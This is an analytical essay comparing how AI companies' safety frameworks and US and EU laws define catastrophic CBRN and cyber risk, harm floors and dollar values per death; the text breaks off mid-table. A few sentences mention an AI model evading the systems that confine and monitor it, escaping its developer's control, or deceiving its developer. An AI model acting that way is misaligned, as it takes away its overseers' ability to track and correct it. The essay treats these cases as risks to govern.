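When choosing which risks to prioritize, Anthropic looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, and for a clear role for AI. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is reason to think AI will change the pattern. It also favors prevention where there would be little warning. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

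Anthropic uses the narrower list for its main risk analysis and strictest safeguards, but its usage policy prohibits all CBRN uses. This division is sensible because the strictest filters can also block legitimate science. Anthropic has had to exempt vetted users from these filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company.

### A threshold set by COVID-19

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy does not specify a number of deaths for this threshold.

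Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold includes a benchmark for harm, which the company changed in May 2026. The February version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, with weapons that had the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The current version requires only that the weapons could cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19.

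That change brought more weapons within the threshold, but Anthropic raised the capability requirement at the same time. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The model would have to enable that team to complete a project that would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if no AI were better than the models of 2023.

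Significant help is therefore no longer enough to meet the threshold. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the revised threshold. The models might not have met the February version either, since it required the potential for much greater damage.

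Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about focusing on that path alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) also criticizes, more broadly, the thresholds that companies write for themselves. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

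Anthropic said it made the revision to track the threat of concern more closely, and the timing alone doesn't show any other motive. Still, the revision shows that a threshold with a clear severity benchmark can shift, because a company can keep the benchmark, or even make it stricter, while changing how much help a model must give to reach the threshold.

The novel-weapons threshold now matters more in practice than the one for known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic already treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as past the known-weapons threshold. For those models, the open question is how far they can replace or speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR wants outside groups to help develop new tests for this, more trials with human participants, and independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic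 had last introduced an automated test for the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026.

### Anthropic's refusal to use a legal definition of catastrophe

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain sense and does not adopt any statutory definition. Where a law such as California's sets specific numbers, Anthropic addresses them in a separate compliance document, much as OpenAI does.

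There is a case for this, because a legal floor of a few dozen deaths would bring many events into a policy meant for the worst ones. But "plain meaning" leaves a wide range of harms unresolved under the known-weapons threshold. The attack on Halabja killed up to 5,000 people, about 100 times OpenAI's regulatory floor, without destabilizing global systems. It isn't clear whether a model that could help someone cause that much harm, and no more, would cross the threshold.

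The gap matters little for Anthropic's strongest models, which already have the stricter safeguards, but it matters more for cheaper and weaker models because the company must still decide whether they need those safeguards.

### Harm levels at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind widened its list of weapon types while OpenAI and Anthropic were narrowing theirs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had thresholds for biosecurity but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version covers all four under CBRN.

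It also makes severity part of the trigger. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two CBRN levels, both for help to people with low to medium resources:

- A model reaches the critical level if its help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- A model reaches the tracked level, which the company added in April 2026, if its help creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

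For a model at either level, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At the critical level, it also prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and recommends a specific level of protection against theft of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) says the aim is to address risks in proportion to their severity.

This is the clearest combination of the two groupings in any of these policies. The label covers weapon types, and the amount of harm determines the response. "Expected harm" also accounts for likelihood, so the critical level is close to a risk threshold. Google DeepMind says it sets such levels by tracing the main paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimum abilities a model would need. Koessler and colleagues propose much the same order, but they would start from a stated limit on risk.

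The thresholds give no numbers for "severe" or "significant", so the line between them depends on the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, welcomes the new level but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Another weakness is that Google DeepMind may consider how often related events have happened, and how bad they were, when it decides whether safeguards are adequate. If past data suggest that misuse is unlikely, weaker safeguards can be enough. That makes sense for common, limited attacks, but the lack of past cases provides little reassurance about a deliberate pandemic.

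Meta's 2025 framework covers only biological and chemical weapons and grades outcomes by impact. Its lowest category concerns known weapons of medium impact and people of low or moderate skill, while the higher ones concern high-impact biological weapons and highly skilled people. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the help a model would have to provide. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria. The framework doesn't define "medium" and "high" by death toll, but the grades separate weapons that a single biological category would combine.

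### The frameworks compared

The 2025 frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon group weapons risks by type, using the CBRN category, and neither sets its thresholds by the amount of harm. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives expert-level instruction that provides a non-expert with material uplift towards producing and using a CBRN weapon, which is the standard Amazon's researchers tried to measure. Microsoft also grades models by how much they would help. Both companies justify their choice of risks in general terms, such as danger to public safety.

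xAI has a low numerical floor. Its 2025 framework focuses on requests that carry a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its main numerical test, however, is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. The same failure rate is acceptable whether the answer would help with an attack that kills 100 people or one that kills a million.

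In the table, "scope" means that severity helps determine which risks a framework covers, and "trigger" means that it helps determine when safeguards apply.

| Framework | Weapon types covered | Harm floor | What severity sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Scope |
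| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, but tier 2 names only biological and chemical | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Scope |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | Known weapons: no number; novel weapons: comparable to COVID-19 | Scope, and trigger for novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN | No number in the thresholds | Scope and trigger |
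| Meta (2025) | Biological and chemical | No number; medium or high impact | Scope and, in part, trigger |
| Microsoft (2025) | CBRN | None | Scope, in general terms |
| Amazon (2025) | CBRN | None | Scope, in general terms |
| xAI (2025) | CBRN | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Scope |

The lowest numerical floor is 50 deaths, and the highest benchmark is COVID-19, which caused roughly 15 million, about 300,000 times as many. Part of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI uses its lower figure to satisfy regulators and Anthropic applies its benchmark only to its most demanding weapons threshold. Even so, two companies could both report that a model had crossed a "catastrophic" weapons threshold and mean very different levels of harm.

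### Weapon type, scale of harm and the main obstacle

Developers combine three principles when they decide what to cover. They list risks by weapon type, use scale of harm to exclude risks that are too small or to set the level at which stricter rules apply, and consider how far AI removes the main obstacle to an attack. Anthropic relied on the third principle when it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI relies on it when it points to the physical barriers to a nuclear weapon.

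The obstacle principle explains some choices that the other two can't. Nuclear weapons are on the CBRN list and would pass any severity test, yet two leading developers give them less attention than chemical weapons because advice from a model can't replace the scarce material needed for a nuclear weapon.

Suppose an attack needs both knowledge and materials, and the chances of having each are independent. A model then raises the chance of having enough knowledge from 10% to 50%. The number of extra deaths to expect from each attempt is

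added deaths = 0.4 × chance of getting the materials × deaths if the attack succeeds

A small attack can deserve more attention than a much larger one. In an invented example where attackers get the materials half the time and a successful attack kills 50 people, the model adds 10 expected deaths per attempt. If they instead get the materials once in 10,000 attempts and success kills 100,000, the model adds four.

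They also show the limits of the principle. If success in the second case killed a million people, the model would add 40 expected deaths, four times as many as in the first. A hard obstacle justifies less attention only if it reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than the death toll increases. Neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's account of physical barriers includes that comparison.

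Obstacles can also change. Models that can run laboratory equipment could reduce the need for practical skill as well as knowledge. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold allows for this by covering a model that completes a biological project by itself. A list based on today's obstacles would need regular review, whereas the maximum harm from a nuclear explosion will stay much the same.

The principle also needs a baseline, because a model can only remove an obstacle that would exist without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold refers to the AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. All three baselines stay fixed as models improve, so they avoid the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

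Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses all three principles. It covers chemical and biological weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19, and it is met if a model can replace the scarce expertise now needed to develop them. This is more informative than a CBRN label but harder to test, because an evaluator has to judge both how much harm an unbuilt weapon could do and whether a model is as useful as a leading specialist.

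### Whether severity tests leave out cyber risks too easily

Anthropic's narrow list of priorities also leaves out cyberattacks, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all include. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks developers have to deal with them in practice. Anthropic still monitors cyber misuse through other programs.

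A severity test can include or exclude cyberattacks, depending on which harms it counts. Cyberattacks rarely kill large numbers of people directly, so a test based on deaths would exclude most of them. OpenAI's definition also counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it can include them. Anthropic refers to the destabilization of global systems, which might or might not cover cyberattacks.

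It also matters whether the test applies to each event or to the total harm. OpenAI is concerned that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and greatly increase their number. If 20,000 attacks each caused $10 million in damage, the $200 billion total would meet the company's definition of severe harm, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion floor in OpenAI's regulatory document.

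Cyber ability can also weaken defenses against other risks. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and enough independence could get around the systems that confine and monitor it, leaving the company less able to track other risks. A severity test based only on an attack's direct damage would not account for this.

The best argument for treating cyber risks more lightly is that defenders can respond. Google DeepMind expects automated defense and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model with dangerous cyber skills, and Anthropic notes that robust defenses against biological and chemical weapons are harder to build. This difference could justify less costly safeguards for cyber risks, but it doesn't show that the remaining harm would be small. Google DeepMind still keeps a cyber threshold for harm "at severe scale."

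## How laws combine weapon lists with harm floors

The harm floor in OpenAI's regulatory framework, 50 people or $1 billion, follows a definition in California law that New York and Illinois have since copied almost word for word. The definition uses both groupings, so an event counts only if it does enough harm and happens through a listed route, such as a CBRN weapon. The European Union's rules have a similar list but set no minimum number of deaths.

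### Two tests in one definition

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the full wording. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", the developer's model must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must pass two tests:

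1. A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The law then excludes some cases, mainly information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

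The two halves of the floor are alternatives, and harm under one doesn't count toward the other. An incident that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Serious injuries count equally with deaths, so an incident could meet the floor without killing anyone, although legislative summaries often describe the floor as 50 deaths. The law doesn't define "serious injury", and the number of people counted as injured in a chemical attack can vary a hundredfold with the definition.

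The definition gives numbers for severity but describes likelihood only with the word "material". The template from Koessler and colleagues would require numbers for both. Two developers could agree on the harm floor and still disagree about whether a one in 1,000 chance of passing it is material.

### How the numbers entered the law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, listed types of weapons but set no minimum number of casualties. It covered powerful models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

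California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, only partly defined its harm floor. A CBRN weapon counted if it caused "mass casualties", which the bill didn't define. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model with little human oversight, counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity, much like the clause on future weapons in the United Nations' 1948 definition.

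Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the follow-up bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his veto message at length. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The quoted passages don't criticize SB 1047's definition of harm.

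The July version of SB 53 set the floor at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, and it had no clause for comparable harms. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, shows that the threshold for people had fallen to 50 by September 2. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists more amendments on September 5.

Lowering the figure from 100 people to 50 widened the definition while legislators were narrowing almost everything else. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), published in September, lists the changes made to satisfy opponents, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the change to 50 people.

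Other changes to the definition had the opposite effect. In July, the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law requires a single incident. If an attacker seriously injured 30 people in each of four linked attacks, the total of 120 would have met the July floor, but none of the attacks would meet the final one. A single attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet the final floor but not the July one.

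The listed routes also became narrower. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Legislators also excluded lost equity value from property damage. When shares in a company worth $100 billion fall 1%, the company loses $1 billion in market value, so without this exclusion a modest cyberattack on a large company might have counted as a catastrophe because of the fall in its share price alone. The committee's September analysis calls the change a clarification and gives no reason for it.

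The exclusion doesn't settle whether other economic losses count toward the $1 billion floor. "Property" includes intangible property, but trade lost while a port is closed, or business lost because people avoid a district, isn't obviously damage to property of any kind. Those losses make up much of the estimated cost of a dirty bomb, so the floor might exclude part of the harm that makes an event one of mass disruption.

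### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set a harm floor of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and the harm had to come through either a CBRN weapon or a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. It didn't have to come from a single incident. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

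Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, Gluck finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. As in California, the amendments lowered the number of people from 100 to 50 but added the single-incident rule. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

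The amendments also removed a causation test. Under the June version, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities. A person carries out almost every weapons attack, so this test could have excluded most of the CBRN cases. Gluck notes that the current standard is broader.

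The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It has the same floor, routes and exclusions as California's law, including the exclusion for equity. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three states' definitions virtually identical. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but developers don't have to publish frameworks until 2028. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, which would make the definition close to a national standard.

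The European Union's AI Act uses a much broader concept, "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must be able to spread at scale, and it can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not include any reference to weapons or a number of casualties.

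The EU's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that make weapons significantly easier to obtain or use and models that increase the impact an attacker could achieve, so it includes both uplift and scale. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and they set their own levels of acceptable risk.

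The table compares the definitions. The last column shows whether severe harm can count if it is caused in a way that isn't on the list.

| Law or draft | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Counted over | Unlisted routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | No number | No number | – | Yes, the list gives examples |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million, but not for weapons | A series of attacks could count for cyber | Yes, if comparably grave |
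| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | Not specified | No |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No |
| California SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No number | No number | – | Yes, if the developer identifies a systemic risk |

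### What the list does

The list of routes gives developers something to test. A company can hire chemists to find out whether its model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, but it can't run a test for harm to "more than 50 people". The list also limits the cases a developer has to consider. Under a harm floor alone, those would include a bridge collapse that killed 60 people because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation, and every other way in which bad advice could injure a crowd.

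In this sense the list limits what a developer has to answer for, although these are not mainly liability laws. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a July 2025 hearing that the bill was about transparency and not liability, according to a CalMatters transcript. The penalties are for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, rather than for causing the harm.

The Assembly committee explained the choice of routes by uplift, following the advice of an expert group Newsom had appointed that lawmakers concentrate on risks beyond those of older tools such as search engines. The committee said each route would have required expert knowledge before the largest AI models existed. That is a good reason to include most CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason to include assault and theft, which have never required an expert, and it doesn't apply to evading a developer's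 control, which isn't a human skill.

The exclusion for public information builds a rough uplift test into the law. It applies only to information available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model, so a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's model would have given the same answer. This prevents some of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

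The evidence legislators considered covered fewer weapon types than the list. SB 53's findings mention biological attacks but no other CBRN weapon. The committee's September analysis discusses biological and chemical weapons but not how AI might help with radiological or nuclear ones. Legislators seem to have adopted the four types as an existing category, as many developers did.

### What the floor does

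The harm floor removes minor cases from that category. Without it, help with a weapon that could injure only one person would count, just as the federal offence of using a weapon of mass destruction covers a pipe bomb. A floor of 50 would exclude most of the CBRN attacks in START's data, even if it counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

The floor is also low enough to include attacks that small groups have carried out. The Tokyo subway attack, with 14 deaths and 54 severe injuries, would meet a floor of 50. It would meet a floor of 100 only if moderate injuries also counted.

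SB 53's harm floor doesn't apply to every "critical safety incident" that developers must report. A single death or injury is enough if it results from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or from loss of control over a model. An attack with a CBRN weapon counts only as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which seems to require more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A developer would therefore have to report that an uncontrolled model had injured one person, but apparently not that its model had helped someone kill ten people with a chemical weapon.

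The committee may have intended a broader definition. Its September analysis includes the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident developers must report immediately. The definition as written appears to require actual harm, unless the model also deceived its developer. The difference could be large for biological weapons, because a warning is most useful before anyone releases the agent.

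### Few people defended the numbers

In these legislative records, only the July analysis explicitly defends the size of the floor, which was then 100 people. It states that "this high threshold" captures "only the most dire situations". The September analysis repeats much of the surrounding passage but omits that sentence, and it doesn't explain the new floor of 50.

Nobody at the committee's last hearing discussed how large a catastrophe had to be either. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assembly member Diane Dixon asks what the worst scenario would be, and Wiener answers with CBRN weapons, attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and very large cybercrimes. The committee then approved the bill by 12 votes to one.

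Opponents mostly attacked other parts of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" and said it lacked clear, objective thresholds. That criticism is fair for "material" risk and "evading control", but odd for the two numbers, which are the clearest part of the definition. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but they did not propose a different floor.

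Supporters didn't defend the numbers in detail either. Anthropic's letter, which the committee's September analysis reproduces, describes the covered risks as a "mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Anthropic's policy uses the word "catastrophic" only for far larger harms.

A floor of 50 could be reasonable even without a stated argument for it. Any floor is partly arbitrary, and this one mainly determines which risks a developer must write about, so a low number is less of a burden than it would be if it triggered expensive safeguards. But a developer shouldn't treat the figure as evidence of how much harm the public would tolerate.

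The harm floor may also stay the same for a long time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but it has no such duty for the harm floor. Illinois requires its emergency management agency to suggest updates to the state's act as a whole, starting in 2029. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but changing a number in the statute would probably take another vote by the legislature.

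### Severe harm by an unlisted route

A closed list excludes some very large events. If a group used a model's advice to plan an attack like September 11, thousands of people could die, but the event would fall outside all three state definitions because the weapon would be conventional and people would be directing the attack. The same applies to Kallenborn's swarm of armed drones if a human directs it.

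The cyber route has a similar gap. Wiener told the September hearing that he worried about models that "make it easier" to shut down the electric grid. Under the final text, making it easier isn't enough, so a blackout that killed hundreds of people might not count if a criminal used a model as an assistant and directed each step of the attack.

Accidents are probably the most serious omission. The CBRN route requires a "weapon", which the laws don't define. The kind of laboratory escape that worries Pannu and colleagues could start a pandemic without anyone having made a weapon. The EU's code avoids this problem by referring to CBRN "attacks or accidents".

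SB 1047's clause on comparable harms would have closed most of these gaps but left developers unsure what to test. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise because it requires developers to study four named risks in detail and look for others. A developer that found another route to mass death would have to assess it, but would not have to prove that it had considered every risk.

### Many small attacks and one very large one

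The single-incident rule suits a bomb or a gas release. It also works for an epidemic that starts from one release, because the harm only has to arise from a single incident and can spread for years afterwards. It works poorly for a model that helps many unconnected people do moderate harm. If one model helped 12 people carry out separate attacks as deadly as those of the 12 criminals in START's data, about 200 people would die, four times the floor, but the attacks would probably not count.

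The earlier wording might not have solved this problem. "Scheme, or course of conduct" would probably have counted several attacks by one group together, but unrelated attackers share only the model. Wiener's other example at the hearing, chatbots that encourage young people to kill themselves, raises the same problem. He said such cases "may or may not" fall within the definitions, but they very likely don't, because separate suicides would be separate incidents.

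Legislatures have good reason not to add up all the harm, because a product with a billion users will eventually contribute to more than 50 deaths. They could instead set a time limit and count all the attacks of one kind that a model materially helped within a year. This would capture a sharp rise in small attacks without adding up a decade of unrelated misuse.

Above the floor, a pandemic that kills 10 million people falls in the same category as an event that seriously injures 51. Even if the two were equally likely, the definition would not require a developer to treat the pandemic as more urgent.

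This is less of a fault in a disclosure law than in a company's own policy, because the floor determines what a framework must cover, while the developer chooses the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. Under SB 53, these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the law's preamble calls for care proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A developer could therefore set stricter triggers for pandemic-class harm and still comply fully.

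A developer could comply with a single threshold for all events that harm more than 50 people. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check that large developers follow their published frameworks, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough for the largest events. Legislators could address this by adding a second, much higher floor and requiring developers to explain what additional safeguards apply above it. The weapon list and the existing floor wouldn't need to change.

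## Putting deaths and money on one scale

A developer that groups risks by scale of harm has to decide whether, say, 50 deaths are worse than $1 billion in damage, because a chemical attack may kill dozens of people and damage very little, while a dirty bomb may close a district and kill almost nobody. Grouping by weapon type avoids this comparison. Most definitions set a minimum number of victims and a minimum dollar amount of damage. Dividing the dollar amount by the number of victims gives an implied exchange rate, the damage that counts as much as one victim.

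### The exchange rates in existing definitions

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025) has floors of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion, which implies a rate of $20 million per person. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as passed in June 2025, had floors of 100 people and $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), has the same floors as SB 53 and therefore the same rate.

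Companies' rates vary more. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) implies $10 million per death. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quoted California's definition, which implies $20 million. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as affecting thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that means 1,000 people and $100 billion, the rate is about $100 million per person. But the definition also fits 9,000 people and $200 billion, which would give about $22 million.

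| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2025 version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | 100 killed | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, and New York as amended | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
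| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The drafters may not have intended any exchange rate. Each floor could be a round number that marks a serious event of its kind. When California's legislators cut the number of people from 100 to 50, they kept the dollar figure the same, which doubled the rate, and nothing in the committee analyses suggests that they noticed. An either-or test also doesn't need a rate, because it doesn't compare deaths with money.

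The inconsistency matters when someone has to rank events. Suppose one attack kills 100 people and damages nothing, while a dirty bomb kills nobody and does $5 billion in damage. At $10 million per death, the dirty bomb is five times as bad. At $100 million, the first attack is twice as bad. OpenAI could get either ranking from its own documents, because the $20 million rate in its regulatory framework also puts the dirty bomb first.

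AI developers rank risks on a single scale of harm. Anthropic, for example, estimates expected damages. This requires adding up different kinds of harm in a common unit, which Anthropic doesn't name.

### How US agencies value a death

US agencies have long converted deaths into money to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that represents preventing one expected death. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. In general,

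value of a statistical life = amount each person would pay ÷ reduction in each person's risk

Economists find out what people would pay for a lower risk of death by asking them in surveys or by observing real choices, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. If workers accepted an added one in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,400 a year, the implied value of preventing one death would be $14 million.

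That is close to what US agencies now use. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The department bases these figures on a review of studies, whose midpoint was $9.0 million in 2013, and updates them for inflation and rising incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

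New York's original rate of $10 million per death is somewhat below the central value, and California's $20 million is near the top of the health department's range. OpenAI's $100 million is about seven times the central value. A company might reasonably set a high rate because it cares more about mass death than about property, but it should do so deliberately.

The comparison is loose because the state laws count a serious injury as equal to a death. The health department values injuries in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. Kearsley values each such year at $726,000 and estimates that a typical 40-year-old has 19.5 of them left, with future years discounted by 3% annually. An injury that permanently halved the person's quality of life would cost about $7.1 million, half as much as a death. Fifty such injuries would cost about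 $350 million, and 50 deaths about $705 million. By this measure, SB 53's floor for people is lower than its floor for money.

The $1 billion floor will also be equivalent to fewer deaths over time, because SB 53's definition doesn't adjust it for inflation. It was equivalent to about 110 deaths at the transportation department's 2012 value and is equivalent to about 70 at the 2025 value.

These figures apply to small changes in the risk of death, as Viscusi (2023) points out in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, and are not the price of a particular person's life. They overstate what people could pay to escape certain death and understate what they would have to be paid to accept it.

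Agencies don't all use the same figure, and some have recently stopped using one. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* reports that the EPA used roughly $11.7 million for decades but in January 2026 stopped putting a value on the health benefits of cutting two major air pollutants. Krupnick criticizes that decision in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its own guidance in February, saying it was out of line with other agencies. The commission's draft had proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. A developer that borrowed an official figure would need to state the agency and the year, and make sure its threshold didn't change every time the agency's policy did.

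### Why the value varies between countries

People with less money can pay less for safety, so estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are lower in poorer countries. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world, all in 2022 dollars. Estimates for the same country also vary with the method used. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2022 was $12.5 million, almost 50% higher than the OECD's US figure.

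Analysts usually take a value from one country and scale it by income:

value in country B = value in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^*e*

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, which sets how quickly the value falls as income falls. The OECD recommends an *e* of 1, so a country with a tenth of US income would have a tenth of the US value, or about $1.4 million. The OECD also suggests testing an *e* of 1.5 for poorer countries, which would lower the value to about $450,000. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, note that researchers know much less about how people in poorer countries value reductions in their risk of death, so these numbers are mostly extrapolations.

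COVID-19 shows how much the scaling changes a ranking. By Viscusi's count, the United States had 17% of the world's reported deaths through 2022 but 43% of their cost. Brazil had about 694,000 deaths and Germany about 161,000, yet Germany's deaths cost $1.51 trillion, more than Brazil's $1.39 trillion.

Scaling the value of a life by income makes some sense for a national safety rule, because the people who pay for the rule are roughly the people it protects. It makes much less sense for an AI model used worldwide, because the people at risk from an attack don't pay for the developer's safeguards. The OECD accepts that a single value may be more appropriate when a group of countries makes policy together, and a developer should use one too. Each victim already counts as one toward the casualty floors in the state laws.

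### Three ways to combine the two measures

Consider an attack that kills 20 people, seriously injures nobody else and does $600 million in property damage.

**Either-or floors.** This is the method in SB 53. The attack is below 50 people and below $1 billion, so it doesn't count.

**A weighted sum.** Each harm becomes a fraction of its floor, and the event counts if the fractions add up to more than 1:

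20/50 + $600 million/$1 billion = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

The attack is exactly at the threshold, and one more death would put it over. This method is equivalent to valuing each death at $20 million, adding the financial damage, and comparing the total with $1 billion. A different value per death would change the result.

| Value per death | Value of 20 deaths | Total with damage | More than $1 billion? |
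|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 million | $800 million | No |
| $14.1 million (health department, central) | $282 million | $882 million | No |
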